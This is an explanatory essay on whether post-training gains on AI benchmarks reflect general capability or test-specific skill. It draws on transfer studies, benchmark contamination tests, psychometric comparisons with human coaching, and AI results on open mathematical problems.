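More seriously, the two sets of scores come from different conditions. The original scores came from the variants' own papers, while Wang and Heckel cut answers off at 3,072 tokens (short pieces of text). This could lower the scores of variants that reason at length, and so shrink their lead. The preparation was also a form of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The results therefore suggest that a modest amount of such training brings a base model close to its published variants, but not that the training is useless.

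### From mathematics to other tasks

To find out how broad a practised skill is, researchers train a model on one kind of task and test it on others.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 existing reasoning models. Most that did well in mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other areas, but models trained by reinforcement learning carried over more of their gains to those areas than models trained by imitation. Because these models differed in many other ways, they then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, using only solutions with the right final answer, and another by reinforcement learning, without showing it any worked solutions.

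The table gives average scores on groups of four benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning: science, programming, planning, medicine | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The paper prints 60.0% instead of 51.0%, but that doesn't match the four scores behind it.

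On the other reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning raised the average by 21 points, about 80% of its gain in mathematics. Two-thirds of this increase came from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. With imitation instead, it rose to 68.6%. Mathematics training is unlikely to improve planning this much by either method, so the base model, like the small Llama model, may have been failing to give answers in the required form.

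Without the planning benchmark, the average gain on the other three was 9.5 points for reinforcement learning and 0.9 for imitation. This still favours reinforcement learning, but its transfer is more modest and varies by subject, with gains of 15.1 points in science, 10.9 in programming and 2.6 in medicine.

Some of the drops in score after imitation may be misleading for the same reason. On a test of recognizing false statements, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. A model can score this low without having forgotten the facts if it no longer answers in the expected form.

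In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics problems from the same collection. Both models improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. One possible reason is that Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and answer questions, while the Qwen base model could still gain from learning to do so. When the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, its programming improved, but not all of its other skills did.

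Imitation also affected the two models differently. Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some knowledge and planning tasks and got worse on many others. The worked solutions came from a larger Qwen model, so they probably resembled what the smaller Qwen would have written. An experiment with only one model can therefore make imitation look more or less harmful than it usually is.

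### Why training can help one task and harm another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the strategies that models use. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after reinforcement learning, and grouped the answers by solution method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. They argue that the training makes methods that worked on the practice problems more common on other problems too, which helps where those methods work but hurts where they crowd out a method that the task needs.

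In one programming task, for example, the model had to write a program that finds places where one piece of text occurs close to another. Before training, all 16 of its answers compared the occurrences pair by pair. Afterwards, 11 of 16 used binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The model had practised only on mathematics, so this was useful transfer to programming.

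After training, about 13% of the model's answers used a method that had not appeared in its 16 answers to the same question before training. Some of these methods may not have been new to the model, because a method it used in 5% of its answers before training would have had a 44% chance of not appearing in any of the 16.

Repeated attempts also help show whether a model can solve new problems or has become more reliable on those it could already solve. After reinforcement learning, the models in most cases solved more problems on a single attempt but fewer when given 1,024 attempts at each. Much of the improvement was therefore in reliability, which is still useful because people rarely want to search through a thousand answers.

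One exception was BoxNet, a task the Qwen model had rarely solved before the training. The model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with a single attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. The training had extended the range of problems the model could solve in practice, even though BoxNet was not a mathematics task.

### Disagreement about transfer

Studies of other models and subjects disagree on which skills transfer to which others. According to *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models post-trained on mathematics, programming or both improved by an average of 11.1% in mathematics and 5.8% in programming, but got 0.3% worse on knowledge-heavy tasks. Training on those tasks, however, improved performance in mathematics and programming. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports limited gains outside mathematics, although reinforcement learning harmed performance there less than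 imitation did.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports almost the opposite pattern. Training on mathematics helped in every other subject tested, while training on the other subjects helped little with mathematics or made it worse. The results are statistical bounds on accuracy, not ordinary scores, and cover a different set of subjects from *Breaking Barriers*, so the two studies may not directly contradict each other. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that transfer varied sharply with the training subject.

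Reinforcement learning can improve a model's mathematics even without practice in mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained small models on ordinary chat requests, using a second model, called a reward model, to score the answers. This improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems did. Training on mathematics problems did not bring comparable gains on open-ended requests, which depended on using the reward model.

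This result counts against the idea that gains in mathematics come mainly from practicing mathematics problems. The chat training may have improved a general capability. Or many kinds of training may teach a base model to make better use of mathematics it already knows, which would fit Wang and Heckel's results. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could repeat the experiment with models that have already had thorough post-training and have less unused skill to bring out.

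Transfer can also be uneven within a single set of tasks. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that practised learning from textbooks in order to write mathematical proofs. It improved by 4.5 points on reasoning with newly supplied specialist knowledge and by 1.2 points on applying unfamiliar systems of rules. But every version trained by reinforcement learning did worse than the original model at carrying out procedures.

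Such losses show that the training had task-specific effects, but they don't rule out a general gain too small to offset those effects.

### New versions of old problems

The closest AI counterpart to an audit test in schools is a set of new questions in the style of an old benchmark. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced an early example, GSM1k, which is modelled on GSM8K. Several families of models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but many of the strongest models did about equally well on both.

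In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made new versions of much harder problems. They used a language model to turn each original problem into a template, a program that fills in new values, and a program that calculates the answer. Each new problem requires the same calculation as the original, but with different numbers, names or wording. Experts checked all the new competition problems and accepted every one.

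The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The results depended on the source of the problems:

| Source | Difficulty for these models | How widely the problems had circulated | Result on new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy | Very widely | Unchanged on average; 15 of 16 models slightly higher |
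| AIME 2024, an American school competition | Hard | Widely | Average fell from 84.5% to 70.3%; all 16 models lower |
| AIME 2025 | Hard | For a shorter time | Fell by about half as much |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard | Much less widely | Essentially unchanged |

The comparison with Beyond-AIME is the most informative, because scores there did not fall as they did on AIME 2024. This suggests that the drop on AIME 2024 was not mainly due to the new versions being harder. They might be harder because competition writers choose numbers that make a problem work out neatly, and random numbers may not. The unchanged scores on GSM8K are a weaker check, because these models can solve almost any problem of that kind. Cheng, Liu and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with particular AIME problems. In two examples they give, a model applied a feature of the old solution to new values for which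 it no longer held.

The size of the drop is uncertain because each AIME year has only 30 problems. The published margins of error account for variation between models but not between problems. If the drop varied from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on the average would be about 11 points either way. The drop on AIME 2024 would still be clear, but the smaller drop on AIME 2025 would not.

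Even after the drop, the models solved 70% of the new AIME 2024 problems on average. Recognizing particular problems can't explain most of that score. The models had learned methods that worked on new values.

Comparisons of old and new questions are much less reliable when nobody has matched their difficulty. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) groups human-written puzzles by posting date. Several models did worse on the most recent puzzles, as they would if they had seen the older ones in training. But scores also fell for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, whose training data extended past the date of the recent puzzles. Lack of exposure can't explain their decline, so the recent puzzles may have been harder. Most of the drops could also have been due to chance, because there were only 56 recent puzzles.

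Newer models can lose points on altered tasks too. The MaxxBench test makes small changes to 89 programming tasks, such as requiring lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Unlike the AIME tests, these had no little-known set of tasks for comparison, so some of the loss may come from the changes making the tasks harder.

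There is separate evidence that Kimi had learned the details of a particular benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a computer and checks the results with hidden tests. The text Kimi K3.1 Pro produced while working included apparent hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. On a task about harmonizing a melody, it listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test would check, though the instructions did not mention them. A model could guess these ranges from music textbooks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also cites a finding that Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after researchers changed the task to contradict it. Guessing is a less likely explanation for that result.

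New questions reveal this kind of memory but, as with matrix puzzles, they don't remove the benefit of having practised that type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on two benchmarks whose questions were considered unlikely to have leaked, because one was new and the other had restricted access. Newer models still scored about 1.5 points higher than older ones on both at equal computation, but that lead disappeared after all the models were trained on other multiple-choice questions.

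## How far the comparison between people and AI models holds

In the comparison between human test scores and AI benchmarks, successive models stand in for generations of people, post-training for coaching, and the general capability factor for g. The argument runs as follows:

1. Scores on different mental tests correlate positively among people, and scores on different benchmarks do the same among AI models.
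2. When human scores rose over generations or after coaching, the gains did not follow those correlations.
3. Post-training resembles coaching, because a model practises on tasks much like those in the benchmark.
4. A jump on a benchmark after a new kind of post-training may therefore be mostly specific to that benchmark.

The human record alone justifies some caution about AI benchmark gains, because scores that are correlated across test-takers need not rise together over time. This is a statistical point, so it would hold even if neural networks had nothing in common with brains. The claim that benchmark gains are mostly narrow is stronger, and it depends on how closely post-training resembles coaching.

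### Skill, intelligence and two students

François Chollet made a similar argument in 2019 when he distinguished skill from intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this definition, a model that needed far more training than another to reach the same score is less intelligent. The definition is hard to apply to commercial models because outsiders rarely know what went into their training.

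In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI companies OpenAI and SSI, compared models with people more directly in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard evaluations yet could introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

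Sutskever imagined two students who take up competitive programming, in which contestants race to solve set problems. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that developers, often without meaning to, let the evaluations they will publish influence how they design their reinforcement learning tasks.

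The equation for test scores gives the same result. Suppose both students score 2.0 SD above average on a contest with a loading of 0.8, and practice contributed 1.2 SD to the heavily trained student's score and 0.4 SD to the other's. The heavily trained student's ability is then (2.0 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 1.0 SD above average, and the other student's is 2.0 SD. The extra practice did no harm, but it made the contest result a weaker sign of ability.

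It is much harder to decide what counts as practice for a model than for a student. A student has some talent before seeing the first contest problem, but nearly everything a language model can do comes from training. Patel suggested that the first phase of training might amount to 10,000 hours of practice that a model gets automatically. Sutskever answered that he knows of no human counterpart to that phase. Childhood and evolution each resemble it in some ways, but a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data. Sutskever thinks the 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply.

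Sutskever's story of the students is an intuition that he did not support with measurements. Experiments with copies of one model had more mixed results, since reinforcement learning on mathematics sometimes also improved performance in science and programming.

### Why broad preparation may count as capability

One response Patel considered is to train models on more kinds of task. If training on coding contests doesn't teach a model good judgment about large programs, developers can train it on that too. Human coaches can do much less of this, because a student who practices matrix puzzles has less time to study law. A developer can train one model on a huge range of tasks and give every customer a copy.

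Epoch AI doubts that this approach has any limit in principle. Even if models have many separate abilities and no deep general one, they could keep improving at almost everything as long as investors pay for the data and computation. But developers would have to pay for each improvement separately.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should stop looking for an intelligence behind the scores. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over the tasks it may meet:

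generality = sum over all tasks of (probability of the task × performance on it)

If generality means how well a model does across the tasks people give it, the definition involves no latent ability, and it doesn't matter how the model acquired its skills. A model becomes more general if post-training improves most of what people ask it to do. One comparison found that models with higher scores on ARC, Chollet's benchmark of abstract puzzles, did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Votes partly reflect style, so this doesn't show that ARC measures nothing useful, but it is evidence against treating a puzzle score as a summary of a model's other abilities.

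Average performance doesn't show which tasks a model fails. One model may fail only the hardest tasks, while another with the same average fails some trivial ones. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard therefore propose a second measure, which is higher when a model's successes are close together on a scale of difficulty. Oddly, by their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond is about 32 times as "general" as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10. The measure may describe how predictable a model's failures are, but it can't replace a measure of how much the model can do.

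They also use learning theory to argue that good performance on many tasks is a better guarantee of performance on new ones. With 100 tasks instead of one, the margin of error in their result is about ten times smaller. However, the guarantee covers only new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the old ones.

To see why that condition matters, suppose customers need 100 kinds of task, and developers train on 90 of them, adding 20 points on each and nothing on the other ten. The average over all 100 rises by 18 points. The model is now more general by the definition above, and most customers would agree. But the expected gain on a new kind of task that resembles none of the 90 is zero. If a general ability had produced the 18 points, the score on the new task should have risen about as much as the rest. How much this matters in practice depends on how often new kinds of work appear and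 how quickly developers can train for them.

Such broad post-training resembles years of schooling more than a short coaching course. Sutskever mentions reports that developers now use more computation for reinforcement learning than for the first phase of training. Among the older Scots, education was directly linked to scores on seven of ten tests, with no sign of a link through g. Models could likewise make useful gains on many tasks with little change in the factor common to them.

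Using more benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. Kearns argues that many imperfect tests of mathematics can together give a good estimate of mathematical ability because their errors tend to cancel, but the effect of preparing for all of them at once doesn't cancel.

### An engineered population

Nobody designs people to do well on tests, but developers build each new AI model to improve on earlier ones, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Two scores may therefore correlate because the models learned from the same data rather than because one mechanism produces both. Benchmark writers also know what current models can do and choose tasks accordingly.

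A benchmark's loading is therefore less dependable than a Wechsler subtest's, because it describes one collection of models and developers' next decisions could change it. The warning from human data still applies to engineered models. American children's scores on Similarities rose far more than their arithmetic scores, even though nobody raised them to do well on Similarities. Since developers do aim at benchmarks, one would expect test-specific gains to be larger among models, unless the training is unusually broad.

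Kearns notes that human populations have nothing like scaling laws, the regular improvement in predicting text that comes from adding parameters, data and computation. According to Sutskever, more training on text prediction improves a model at everything, more or less uniformly, while developers have to choose reinforcement learning tasks one by one. If he is right, gains from post-training need not follow the general capability factor. The Flynn gains did not follow the correlations between tests within a generation either, so the analogy holds better on this point than the lack of human scaling laws suggests.

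The comparison fails more clearly when people use human exams to judge models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 compared the model's results on law school and graduate admission tests with the distribution of human scores. Universities can learn something about applicants from those tests because certain skills tend to go together in people. Sühr and colleagues point out that the same test can have different factor loadings (how strongly its scores relate to underlying abilities) when models take it, which limits what a score predicts. A model that scores as well as a good law student may lack abilities that almost every good law student has.

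### Scores without a fixed unit

Unlike centimetres, IQ points and benchmark percentages are not units of a fixed size. Going from 60% to 70% on a benchmark may take a different increase in ability than going from 80% to 90%. This makes it harder to divide a gain into general and test-specific parts.

The estimated test-specific gain can depend on the scale used for scores. Suppose three reference models score 60%, 70% and 80%, and a new model scores 90%. In percentages, the new model is 2.0 SD above the reference average. Researchers often use the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer instead, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the new model is 2.7 SD above average. If other benchmarks imply that general capability should add 2.0 SD, the test-specific gain is zero in percentages and 0.7 SD in log-odds. The models rank in the same order on both scales, so comparing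 rankings can't show which scale is right.

The choice of scale also affects how fast progress appears to be. METR, a research organization, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimates were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. That increase was larger in minutes than all the progress before it, but it amounted to 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight to get from one minute to 293.

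Standard deviations are also a problem because they depend on which models a researcher includes. A 10-point gain is 0.5 SD in a set of models whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and 2 SD in one where it is 5 points. A psychologist can use a representative sample of a country's population as the reference group, but models have no obvious equivalent.

Scores also stop being comparable when the questions change. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that equal scores on different sets of questions can reflect different levels of ability, citing the two versions of Hugging Face's leaderboard. New editions of IQ tests raise the same problem.

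Researchers can't retest the Dutch conscripts of 1952 as they were at 18, but they can give an AI model from 2024 a benchmark written in 2026, as long as someone has kept the model available. A stored model doesn't change with age or retain anything from earlier tests.

Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. If a model's score on a benchmark doesn't change, the gain is zero whether it is measured in percentages, log-odds or standard deviations. A large gain on the trained tasks and none on several others is therefore strong evidence of narrow improvement, provided the other tests could have detected a gain.

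### Open mathematical problems as an outside test

Researchers have little evidence of what higher matrix scores have enabled people to do. For AI, such evidence appeared in mathematics in 2026. The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture in May. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described Erdős's problems as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes. Mathematicians were then trying to work out what made those problems unusual and what that implied for the rest of mathematics.

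On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most of the broad areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), its model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with internal Claude models. Three days later Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, meaning that no reasonably short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large matrix, a close relative of the determinant. In *167 Years, Then a Week*, Herbst (2026) calls the problem a warm-up for the most famous open question in computer science,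 whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

Open problems are like an audit test with no answer key. A model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had written, and familiarity with multiple-choice questions won't help it find one. The results therefore show that AI progress in mathematics isn't only skill at benchmarks.

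The skill is also broad within mathematics. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, and most of the rest settled general statements. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own techniques in the solutions to two of the problems, which he considers about as different as problems can be. Experts also did not have to guide the model through each proof. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all the results came from a single AI agent with a single prompt.

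What the proofs imply about other subjects is less clear. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably trained these models on a lot of mathematics. If so, the results show that training on known mathematics carried over to new mathematics. That is a much bigger step than from one school test to another, but it is still within one subject. Outsiders also can't link the proofs to a jump on a particular benchmark, because the models were internal and nobody has published a comparison with a version trained differently.

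Failed attempts also matter less in mathematics than in most work. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, which means it succeeded at least partly on 9% of them. That is an extraordinary result in mathematics, where one correct proof is enough and a computer can often check it. In nursing or bookkeeping, one success among many attempts is of little use, and mistakes may go unnoticed for months. The 9% doesn't show how reliable the model would be at routine work, because these problems had defeated specialists.

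Long proofs require planning, checking and combining ideas from different fields, and these skills probably help to some extent elsewhere. But when American schools taught matrix puzzles in the hope of improving mathematics, arithmetic scores barely improved. Whether a model has become better at law or medicine therefore has to be tested in those fields. The practical value of the proofs themselves is a separate question. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct uses for the October results, but expected some once people understand the ideas behind them.

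### An invented benchmark jump

All the numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory trains one copy of a model with a new method aimed at mathematics and leaves another copy unchanged. On benchmarks that the training did not target, the trained copy's lead implies a rise of 0.3 SD in general capability. The targeted mathematics benchmark has a loading of 0.8, so the expected gain there is

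0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 SD

The actual gain is 1.0 SD, which leaves 0.76 SD to explain. To account for the whole gain, general capability would have had to rise by 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.25 SD, about four times as much as the other benchmarks suggest.

The extra 0.76 SD could come from memory of particular questions, familiarity with the answer format, or mathematical skill that the other benchmarks don't require. The trained copy may also use more computation on each question by writing longer answers. Researchers can check this by giving both copies the same limit on answer length.

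Part of the 0.76 SD could also come from an error in the expected gain. The untargeted benchmarks may have been too easy to show a larger rise, or the training may have damaged some of the skills they test. The loading may mostly reflect differences in model size, which would make it a poor guide to the effects of training.

To separate these explanations, the laboratory gives both copies two new mathematics tests, each with a loading of 0.8.

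| Test | Trained copy's lead | Likely reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 1.00 SD | – |
| New questions in the same style | 0.90 SD | 0.10 SD came from memory of the old questions |
| New questions in an unfamiliar format | 0.70 SD | 0.20 SD came from familiarity with the format |

If the expected gain of 0.24 SD is right, the remaining 0.46 SD is mathematical skill beyond what general capability explains. A company that needs mathematics would have good reason to pay for that skill.

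No number of extra mathematics tests can show whether general capability rose by 0.3 SD or by 1.25 SD. The laboratory needs a new test in an unrelated field, such as planning hospital shifts, that nobody could have prepared the model for. It can first give the test to older models to estimate the test's loading on general capability. With a loading of 0.6, the trained copy should lead by 0.18 SD if general capability rose by 0.3 SD, and by 0.75 SD if it rose by 1.25 SD.

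If one SD on this test is 15 percentage points, the two predictions are leads of 2.7 and 11.3 points. With 400 questions and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the copies is about 3.5 points if their errors are unrelated. A lead of 11.3 points would stand out, but a lead of 2.7 points would be hard to tell from zero. To distinguish a rise of 0.3 SD from no rise, the laboratory would need about seven such tests, preferably each in a different field.
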